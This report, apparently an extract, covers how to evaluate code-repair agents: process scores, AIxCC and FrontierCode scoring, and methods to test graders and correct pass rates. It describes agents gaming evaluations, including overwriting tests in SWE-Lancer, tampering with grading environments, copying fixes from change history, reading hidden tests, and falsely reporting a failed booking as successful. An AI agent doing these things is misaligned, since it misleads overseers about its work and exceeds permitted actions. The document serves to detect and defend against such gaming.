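| Model | Pass rate | Quality of passing runs | Quality of failing runs | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) | 55.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) | 57.7 | 1.0% |
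| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) | 42.4 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) | 37.4 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) | 34.6 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) | 37.7 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) | 39.3 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) | 47.1 | 4.1% |

Every model ranks differently by process quality than by pass rate. GPT-4o rises from last place to third. The order by process quality is the same on the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't rise just because it solved easier tasks.

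The quality score can't replace the pass rate, because a failing run can in principle reach 90 points. Sonnet 4.5's failing runs scored higher on average than GPT-4.1's passing runs. Sahoo and colleagues present the score as a complement to the pass rate and propose using it to choose training examples, compare models with similar pass rates and judge the risk of deploying an agent.

The argument from risk is the strongest, especially for systems where mistakes are hard to undo. An outcome check examines only the final state. Suppose an agent repairs a hospital's booking service by restarting components at random until the alarm stops, and while doing so removes the password from the patient database for ten minutes. The run passes because the service ends up healthy and the password is back, but no hospital would accept such a repair. Even Incident-Arena's safety gate could miss a forbidden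 change that the agent later reversed, if the gate compared only the settings before and after the run, but the trajectory would show the change.

A weak process probably also leads to worse patches. An agent that keeps editing until its tests pass has many chances to produce a wrong patch that passes them, as with the repeated attempts discussed earlier. If hidden tests miss some of those patches, the record of the run may contain signs of a problem that the test result does not show.

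### Whether a weak process means a worse repair

The evidence for that last claim is indirect. A related score, which leaves out the test result, separated passing from failing runs with an AUROC of 0.766, where guessing would give 0.5. Some separation was likely because Sahoo and colleagues built the references from passing runs and chose the weights to maximize it on another set of runs. Like Xu and Wu's result for self-run tests, the figure compares passing runs with failing ones. An evaluator who already has the test results needs to know whether wrong patches are more common among Lucky Passes than among other passes, and Sahoo and colleagues didn't retest the patches to check this.

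They did sort the Lucky Passes into five types. The last column gives the concern that each type most plausibly raises.

| Type of run | Runs | Average steps | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, without any verification | 19 | 3.2 | untested patch |
| Repeated attempts until one passed | 42 | 35.6 | cost, possibly a wrong patch |
| Fix classed as incomplete | 41 | 12.1 | wrong patch |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 | 50.4 | cost |
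| Unusual but valid route | 15 | 15.5 | none |

Excluding runs that took unusual but valid routes lowers the share of Lucky Passes to 9.4 percent. In some of the remaining runs, the clearest problem is inefficiency. In one Django task, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix in step 6, and the tests passed in step 43. It then explored for another 57 steps, and the run used 2.6 million tokens. The extra exploration was wasteful, but nothing suggests that the fix was wrong.

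Sahoo and colleagues judged 41 fixes incomplete based on their trajectories, which covered only 16.7 percent of the reference on average. A short, correct repair could have equally low coverage, because the reference also includes steps for reading files and running tests. If the fixes were known to be incomplete, they would be the best evidence that a weak process produces wrong patches.

One of the 41 runs was on a task from Requests, a Python library for web requests. GPT-5.3-Codex read some files, wrote a script to reproduce the failure and stopped without editing the library, yet the run counts as a pass. A passing run by GPT-4.1 on the same task also contains no edit. This should be impossible on SWE-bench, where at least one test fails on the original code. Either the trajectories are missing an edit or the recorded test results are wrong. The task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky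 Passes, so it is worth checking. Trajectories are worth keeping even if they aren't scored, because they can help find possible errors in the outcome data.

An evaluator could test the claim by pairing each Lucky Pass with a better-ordered pass on the same task and giving both patches to reviewers who don't know which is which. Pairing by task matters because ten tasks produced 63 percent of the Lucky Passes. The evaluator would also need a larger sample than this one. If 10 percent of ordinary passes and 20 percent of Lucky Passes were wrong, a simple comparison of 122 patches from each group would detect the difference only about 60 percent of the time.

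Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to treat process separately from outcome, as a matter of resource use and risk. Resource use is easy to measure in tokens, minutes or money. For risk, the evaluator can list forbidden actions, such as removing a password, and fail any run whose trajectory contains one. Neither measure requires the agent to follow a particular route to the repair.

### Points for evidence and repair in the AI Cyber Challenge

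The AI Cyber Challenge combined evidence and repair in one score, with money at stake. DARPA, a US military research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 to encourage systems that find and fix security flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 projects based on real open-source software. Many of its authors belonged to finalist teams, including the winner, Team Atlanta, and others worked for the organizer.

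The official scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), defines the score for each project as

accuracy multiplier × (vulnerability points + patch points + assessment points + bundle points).

A system could earn points in four ways:

- **Vulnerability:** 2 points for an input that reliably makes the program crash.
- **Patch:** 6 points for a patch that builds, passes the functional tests and removes at least one vulnerability. It has to stop every known crashing input for that vulnerability, including inputs found by other teams.
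- **Assessment:** 1 point for correctly judging whether a supplied report describes a real flaw.
- **Bundle:** extra points for correctly linking findings that concern the same flaw. Linking a crashing input to its patch earns half of their combined points, and including a matching report adds 3 more. A wrong link costs points.

The values for vulnerabilities, patches and assessments fall steadily to half by the deadline. The table shows the score for one flaw with no supplied report, assuming the system submits everything for that flaw immediately and submits nothing else on the project.

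| Submission | Points before multiplier | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing input | 2 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Working patch | 6 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| Both, linked | 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 | 1.00 | 12.0 |
| Crashing input linked to a patch that doesn't stop it | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

This formula is a weighted sum with an extra term that adds points only when the evidence and the repair match. A crashing input without a patch gets a sixth of the full score, whereas the process without a repair got 70 percent in the leap-day example. An agent that claims a repair that doesn't work loses more than half the points it would have received for the evidence alone. The evidence is also hard to fake, because the organizers run each input to see whether the program crashes.

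The time rule somewhat weakens the priority on repair. When a report is supplied, a system that acts at once can earn 4 points for evidence alone (2 for the crash, 1 for the assessment and 1 for linking them), which is more than the 3 points for a patch submitted alone at the last minute.

AIxCC defines the multiplier as 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of a team's counted submissions on a project that are accurate. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a finalist's paper, gives it as 1 − (1 − r)/4, apparently because the exponent turned into a divisor.

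| Accurate submissions | Official formula | Formula in the finalist's paper |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.75 |

Zhang and colleagues report score reductions of 6 percent at 50 percent accuracy and 13 percent at 40 percent, which confirms the official version of the formula. The two versions differ most for a system that guesses. If it submits ten patches for a flaw and one works, it gets about 2 of the 6 points under the official formula and 4.7 under the other.

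The official penalty is mild in less extreme cases. Only 31.7 percent of the team Theori's patch submissions counted as accurate, and the multiplier lowered the team's score by about 7 percent. Duplicate patches also count as inaccurate, and most of the bad submissions came in bursts on a few projects. The penalty still moved Theori from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits, because it lowered Theori's score from 227.0 to 210.7 points and Trail of Bits' score only from 220.0 to 219.4.

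The final ranking reflects more than repair ability. According to Zhang and colleagues, system stability explains most of the gap between teams, since several systems failed partway through. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest total for crashing inputs but finished sixth, because it lost most of its patch points to a fault in its submission software. Its low patch score accurately reflects how few accepted repairs it delivered, but doesn't show how well its system could write them.

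Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), who built the patching part of the winning system, point out in *PATCHISLAND* that the organizers manually validated patches after the final. Teams therefore needed correct patches, not merely plausible ones. The scoring guide also bans unrealistic fixes, such as preventing a program from freeing the same memory twice by deleting every instruction that frees memory.

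Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents the competition's planted flaws together with inputs that trigger them. Experts then reviewed the patches that had passed the build, the crash test and the functional tests, and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38 percent) and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent (46 percent). Some of the rejected patches limited how many times an endless loop could repeat instead of correcting its cause. With automatic checks alone, the 6 points for a repair would often have gone to patches that the experts rejected. Changing the weights in the score would not make those checks more accurate.

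### Several gates in FrontierCode

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has a stricter design. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The benchmark measures whether a maintainer would merge the agent's change, so it covers more than defect repair.

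For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks each as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover faults that would stop a merge, such as wrong behavior, damage to existing code or changes outside the permitted scope. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

Three of the checks deal with problems that ordinary hidden tests leave open:

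- **Submitted tests.** The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, as in Xu and Wu's replays. A test that expects the wrong result or calls a newly added function can still meet this condition.
- **Scope.** The grader can restrict which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. A language model can also judge whether a change stays within, say, a single function. These limits catch unrelated edits, but a tight limit could reject a sound repair in an unexpected place.
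- **Adapted tests.** If a good solution uses different function names or error messages from the reference, a language model adjusts the tests or the program so that they fit together. This reduces false rejects of the kind OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. It also introduces a new risk, because the model could adjust away a real fault.

Each added blocker is another chance to reject a good change. If a task has five blockers and each independently rejects 3 percent of good changes, about 14 percent of good changes score 0.

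A zero also doesn't always mean that the program behaves wrongly. In one C++ task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but the change failed a blocker because the two outputs could diverge if someone later modified the function. That may be a good reason not to merge the change. An evaluator who wants to count repaired defects would need the behavior and regression results separately from the style and scope results.

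An average score of 34 percent can mean that 34 percent of runs passed every blocker with full marks, or that 68 percent passed with half marks. Lu and colleagues therefore also define a pass rate, which counts the runs that clear all blockers. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows only the average score for that later version. In that version, a run also gets 0 if the agent unfairly looks up the solution on the internet.

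At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. Epoch AI lists versions 1.1 and 2.0 separately, and a score from one version should not serve as a baseline for another.

Cognition has a commercial interest in what counts as good code, since it sells a coding agent and, according to its *Research* page, trains its own models for software engineering. The best model at launch came from another company, which is some evidence against simple favoritism. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria and makes its accuracy claim hard to assess. The launch post describes the improvement over SWE-Bench Pro as an 81 percent lower false positive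 rate in one place and as 81 percent fewer misclassifications of both kinds in another. Someone choosing a repair agent would learn more from the results for each blocker than from either figure.

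## Testing the grader and correcting its score

Any method of combining process and outcome depends on a grader that can tell repaired defects from unrepaired ones. Before running any agent, the evaluator can test the grader on patches known to be right or wrong. After the agents run, people can judge a sample of their patches to estimate how often the grader errs. The evaluator can then use a short formula to estimate the repair rate from the pass rate and the grader's error rates.

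Several of these tests come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The checklist includes checks of whether an automatic solver can complete each task, how a trivial agent scores, and how well an AI judge agrees with people. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten widely used benchmarks and found faults in the task setup of seven, faults in the grading of seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten.

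### Submissions with a known answer

For the leap-day defect, an evaluator could submit the following:

| Submission | Right verdict | Likely cause of the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gold patch | pass | broken environment, unstable test or faulty parser |
| No change | fail | credit that does not depend on the repair |
| Special case for 2024 | fail | too few test inputs |
| No repair, but the test files replaced with tests that always pass | fail | tests within the agent's reach |
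| No repair, but a report that describes a tested fix | fail | credit for the agent's claims |
| Correct rewrite that uses a standard date library | pass | tests that require details of the gold patch |

The first test is to grade the gold patch, because if it fails, agents' failures on that task mean nothing. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Veritas* on several benchmarks to find tasks with reliable verdicts. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the reference solution failed its own tests on 22 of 66 tasks and got no verdict on 10 more, and one environment did not build. They attribute these failures to their own setup, not to the benchmark, and excluded the tasks. Without this check, they could have counted failures on half of the tasks against the agents.

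The evaluator should submit the gold patch several times, since an unstable test may pass once by luck. Resubmitting the patch before each new evaluation is also worthwhile if the tasks depend on anything outside the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in the benchmark OSWorld had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

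A passing gold patch shows that the grader can accept a correct repair. A grader that accepts everything would also pass this test, so the next submission is a run that changes nothing, which the grader should reject.

### When doing nothing earns credit

An agent that does nothing should score 0 on a task with a real defect. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays the same. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 percent of the airline tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on many benchmarks, GPT-5 and o3 also scored lower than the empty-response agent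 on the airline tasks, at 30 and 20 percent.

Leaving the database unchanged is the right result on these tasks, but the grader cannot distinguish an agent that refused for a good reason from one that never read the request. Repair benchmarks have the same problem if they include code without a defect, as Wynter's did. An evaluator can report results on such tasks separately and require the agent to state that it found nothing to repair. The evaluator should also report the score for doing nothing next to every agent's score.

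Others have since corrected parts of τ-bench. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, and the leaderboard's cleaned version removes them. The reasons include wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, but not that an agent gets credit for doing nothing. *SABER* (2025) introduced another corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, which has clearer policies and fewer annotation errors. The successor benchmark, described in *τ²-Bench* (2025), can also check whether the agent took required actions or gave the customer required information.

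But not every task uses these extra checks. In November 2026, Zhang, Bai and colleagues reported that a run that does nothing still gets full marks on 23 of τ²-bench's airline tasks. The reference solution to these tasks leaves the database unchanged, and the grader checks only the database. τ²-bench therefore still has the flaw that Zhu and colleagues found in its predecessor.

A grader that rejects a do-nothing run may still accept an incomplete repair. To test for this, Zhang, Bai and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the gold patches of the coding benchmark DeepSWE. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches got full marks, even though the researchers considered DeepSWE's graders the strongest they had examined. Removing single lines was less informative. A patch missing one line passed on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of them the missing line was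 only a comment or documentation. An evaluator who builds incomplete patches should first confirm that each one is wrong.

### When an agent can change the tests

SWE-Lancer consists of more than 1,400 freelance software jobs. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced engineers verified the tests for its programming tasks three times. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could nevertheless score 100 percent without solving any task. The tests were in a password-protected archive on the agent's file system. Listing or overwriting the files in the archive did not require the password, so an agent could replace each test with one that always passes.

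OpenAI updated the dataset in July 2025 so that tasks no longer need an internet connection. The announcement does not mention access to the tests, so it doesn't confirm that OpenAI repaired this flaw. Anyone using the current version should check by submitting a run that overwrites the tests and repairs nothing. A run that does nothing is not enough because it leaves the tests intact.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100 percent on three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving any task. It worked because the graders ran the tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify. To prevent this, an evaluator can apply the patch to a fresh copy of the project, restore the original test files and settings, and keep the program that records the verdict where the patch cannot alter it.

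### Judges that accept a convincing report

A grader that only runs tests is unaffected by the agent's account of its work. That account may mislead an AI judge that reads the agent's trajectory, so the evaluator should test the judge by submitting unrepaired code with a confident report of success.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured this kind of error in real runs. In one τ-bench run, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amounts did not add up, but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. A judge with a generic rubric passed the run. Their false-pass probe takes all runs that failed the benchmark's own check and counts how many the judge passes.

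Quinn and colleagues then tried to improve the judge by deriving its rubric from known outcomes:

1. The judge starts with the generic rubric and scores a small batch of training runs.
2. A model receives the runs that the judge scored wrongly, together with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. It has to describe evidence that is visible in a run, such as a failed tool call.
3. The candidate rubrics compete on separate validation runs, and the one that agrees most often with the true outcomes wins.
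4. The winning rubric stays fixed, and the judge applies it to new runs without access to their outcomes.

Agreement on the validation runs rose from 17 to 20 of 26. The table shows results for 62 new τ-bench runs, 52 that failed and 10 that succeeded.

| Judge's instructions | Failed runs passed | Successful runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 of 52 | 2 of 10 |
| Generic rubric with four labeled examples | 17 of 52 | 3 of 10 |
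| Rubric derived from outcomes | 6 of 52 | 2 of 10 |

The false-pass rate fell by a third, from 17.3 to 11.5 percent, although Quinn and colleagues describe this as about half as many false passes. The difference comes from three runs and is not statistically significant (p = 0.248). On WebShop, a simulated online store, the two rubrics gave 23 and 22 false passes among 47 failed runs.

Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter most, because they allow a broken agent to be used, whereas a false fail only leads to a retry. But a judge could avoid all false passes by failing every run. With the derived rubric, the judge missed 8 of the 10 successful runs, and only 2 of the 8 runs it passed were successes. Some of the successes it missed may be mislabeled, since τ-bench can count doing nothing as a success. The judge was a small model with about seven billion parameters, and a stronger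 one may do better.

For repair agents, the method is worth trying on patches that people have already labeled, but an evaluator should measure the judge's false passes and false failures on other patches before using it. Adding labeled examples to the instructions takes less work, but it raised the false-pass rate here.

### Correct fixes that differ from the gold patch

To find out whether the grader rejects good repairs, the evaluator needs a correct fix that differs from the developers' fix. Such fixes are common. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 177 patches judged correct, in which 45 had different code from the developers' patches and some changed different parts of the program. The grader is too strict if it rejects the alternative fix because of something that neither the issue nor the program's existing behavior requires.

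AI judges also need to be tested on correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. In the benchmark MCP-Atlas, a model judges answers against a list of facts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues gave this judge correct paraphrases of the reference answers, and it rejected 47 of 500. When they submitted identical input twice, the verdict changed on 72 of the 500 tasks, so part of the error is not caused by wording. Scoring every submission several times would at least show which verdicts are unstable.

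Excessive strictness is a particular risk when an AI system writes the grader. Veritas, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues built to write graders, produced ones that rejected 97 percent of Terminal-Bench runs in which the agent did nothing, but accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions. The benchmarks' official graders more often erred by accepting wrong work.

### Judging a random sample by hand

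Submissions invented by the evaluator cover only mistakes that someone thought of. To estimate how often the grader is wrong about real patches, people have to judge a random sample of the patches it passed and another of those it failed. The samples have to be random because suspicious cases, like the ones OpenAI audited, contain more grading errors than the rest.

The reviewers should not know the grader's verdict. OpenAI had each of its five engineers judge independently from the task description, the tests and the gold patch, which keeps one reviewer's mistake from spreading to the others. Reviewers can also be too strict, as METR's maintainers were with patches their own projects had merged, so it helps to mix in some unlabeled gold patches.

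Reviewers need a procedure for deciding whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault in a failed run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) provides one for τ-bench. The reviewer first checks whether the agent broke an explicit rule, then whether it ignored a central part of the request. If the agent did either, the reviewer blames the agent. The reviewer blames the benchmark only if the agent did neither and a fault in the task best explains the failure. For code repair, the explicit rules would be the task's instructions and the project's written requirements.

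### Correct patches that the agent did not work out

Reviewers should look at how the agent produced a passing patch as well as whether the patch is correct. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call a pass unearned if it does not reflect the ability that the task is meant to test. In the most common kind of deliberate exploit they found, the agent looked up the developers' solution in the project's change history. They deal with unearned passes in three stages:

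1. **Detection.** A program searches the records of passing runs for warning signs, such as commands that read the change history. A language model then judges each run, a second one challenges the verdict, and another settles disagreements.
2. **Repair of the benchmark.** The maintainers block the agent's access to the information and replay the recorded exploit to confirm that it no longer works. They also check that an honest solution still passes.
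3. **Fresh evaluation.** Agents attempt the repaired task again, and the same judges examine any new passes.

The last stage is necessary because an agent may find the same information elsewhere. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a repair had blocked access to the change history but left a readable copy of the hidden test in another place, and one of seven new attempts read it. The replay had not revealed this copy because it repeated only the original route. After the maintainers removed the copy, one new attempt passed legitimately and none accessed the hidden test.

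The evidence for the full procedure comes from only three tasks. To check the judges, two researchers labeled 39 runs by hand. The judges matched all 31 labels on which the researchers agreed, but this sample is too small to estimate their error rate precisely.

A pass can be unearned without being a false accept. An agent that copies the developers' fix for the day counter has repaired the day counter, so the patch belongs in the repair rate. But a buyer can learn little from that pass about how the agent would handle a defect that nobody has fixed yet. The evaluator should therefore record how the agent got the patch separately from whether the patch is correct.

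### From the pass rate to the repair rate

Two error measures link the pass rate to the repair rate. Sensitivity is the share of correct patches that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect patches that it fails. Let r be the true repair rate, s the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the observed pass rate. The grader passes a share s of the correct patches and a share 1 − c of the incorrect ones, so

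p = s·r + (1 − c)(1 − r).

Collecting the terms with r gives p = 1 − c + r(s + c − 1), and therefore

r = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Suppose an agent has a pass rate of 70 percent, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The corrected repair rate is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55, or 54.5 percent. With 1,100 defects, the numbers would be as follows:

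| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Incorrect patch | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 770 | 330 | 1,100 |

The developer then releases a new version that still repairs 600 defects, but the grader's specificity on its incorrect patches is 0.49, so it passes 255 of the 500. Total passes rise from 770 to 825, and the pass rate rises from 70 to 75 percent without any additional repairs.

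Correcting the new pass rate with the old specificity gives 0.35 / 0.55, or 63.6 percent, an apparent gain of nine points. Correcting it with the new specificity gives 0.24 / 0.44, or 54.5 percent, the same as before. An outdated correction can therefore make an agent seem to repair more defects when only the kind of mistakes it makes has changed.

The formula requires s + c to be greater than 1. If the sum is 1, the grader passes correct and incorrect patches equally often, so the pass rate contains no information about repairs. A result below 0 or above 100 percent means the error rates do not apply to the runs or the samples were too small.

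### Why each new agent needs a new measurement

Specificity depends on which incorrect patches an agent submits, so it can change even if the grader stays the same. Suppose all incorrect patches either change nothing relevant or handle one case specially, as the 2024 patch does. The grader rejects every patch of the first kind and accepts every patch of the second. The agent's old version submitted 300 of the first kind and 200 of the second, which gives a specificity of 0.60. The new version submitted 245 and 255, which gives 0.49.

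Choosing versions by their pass rate tends to lower specificity, through the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Sensitivity can change too, for example if a new agent often solves problems in ways that the test writers didn't anticipate.

Both measures can change when a grader is used on a new set of patches. Wu and colleagues give results for PATCH-SIM, an older method that judges a patch by how it changes the program's execution. In the original study, it accepted all 29 correct patches and rejected 62 of 110 incorrect ones. On a later set, it accepted 7 of 10 correct patches and rejected 210 of 493 incorrect ones, so its specificity fell from 56 to 43 percent. A new mix of tasks can also change the specificity. In Quinn and colleagues' experiment, the judge with the derived rubric passed 2 of 36 failed retail runs but 4 of 16 failed airline runs.

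Agents from a single company can also differ sharply in how they pass. On SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found confirmed exploits on 24 percent of the compared tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, 73 percent with Claude Fable 5 and 11 percent with Claude Fable 5.1. These figures are a good reason not to reuse an old audit for a new model, although they are not specificities and the test conditions varied.

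### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

Evaluators only have estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and the correction passes on the errors in both. If n is the number of runs, and people measured sensitivity on a correct patches and specificity on b incorrect ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + r²·s(1 − s)/a + (1 − r)²·c(1 − c)/b] / (s + c − 1).

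Dividing by s + c − 1, which is 0.55 in the example, increases the error from every source. The table shows approximate 95 percent intervals for the agent with 770 passes in 1,100 runs.

| Estimate | Value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 70.0% | 67.3% to 72.7% |
| Corrected rate, error rates known exactly | 54.5% | 49.6% to 59.5% |
| Corrected rate, 400 correct and 400 incorrect patches judged | 54.5% | 47.9% to 61.2% |
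| Corrected rate, 100 correct and 100 incorrect patches judged | 54.5% | 44.3% to 64.8% |

With 100 patches of each kind, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity. Even unlimited additional runs would reduce the margin of error only from about 10 to 9 points, so judging more patches is a better use of the evaluator's effort. With 100 incorrect patches from each version, the evaluator would detect a drop in specificity from 0.60 to 0.49 only about a third of the time.

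The correction is useless for a poor judge because it magnifies small changes in the observed pass rate. In Quinn and colleagues' experiment, the judge with the derived rubric had a sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.885. The correction divides by the sum of these minus one, which is 0.085, so a two-point rise in the observed pass rate would raise the corrected rate by about 24 points.

If people have judged a random sample of the new agent's own passes and failures, they can estimate the repair rate more precisely without the formula. In the example, 74.0 percent of the passing patches and 9.1 percent of the failing ones are correct, so the repair rate is 0.70 × 74.0 + 0.30 × 9.1, which is again 54.5 percent. Judging 140 passes and 60 failures gives a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 10 points for the formula with 200 patches from elsewhere. The formula is useful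 when the labeled patches come from another source, but only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on them as on the new agent's patches.

### A reporting form

A published repair rate should come with the pass rate, the do-nothing score, both error rates and their sample sizes, the interval, and the number of undecided cases. Wu and colleagues propose describing each verdict with a five-dimension profile rather than a score, because strong evidence on one dimension does not make up for weakness on another. They have not yet measured whether different people would fill in the profile the same way.

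The form below applies the profile to a made-up run. The agent's patch gives February an extra day every fourth year and passes both hidden tests.

| Dimension | What to record | Entry for the leap-day patch |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests and when, and what the agent saw | The developers wrote the hidden tests for 2023 and 2024. The evaluator added 2000, 2028 and 2100 before the run. The agent saw the issue, which contains the 2024 dates, and the result of its own test for 2024. |
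| Behavioral scope | Which behavior the tests cover | Ordinary years, leap years, century years, existing callers and invoice totals. Dates before 1583 are outside the scope. |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results come from, and whether they share a source with the patch | The issue for 2024, the Gregorian calendar for the other years, and existing code for callers and invoices. The agent's model supplied none of them. |
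| Execution integrity | Environment, repeated runs, skipped tests and errors | Clean build, three runs with identical results, no skipped tests or timeouts. In the same environment, the gold patch passed and the unchanged code failed. |
| Label adjudication | Final label, deciding evidence and disagreements | Symptom only. The function returns 2 instead of 1 for 28 February to 1 March 2100. Two reviewers agreed. |
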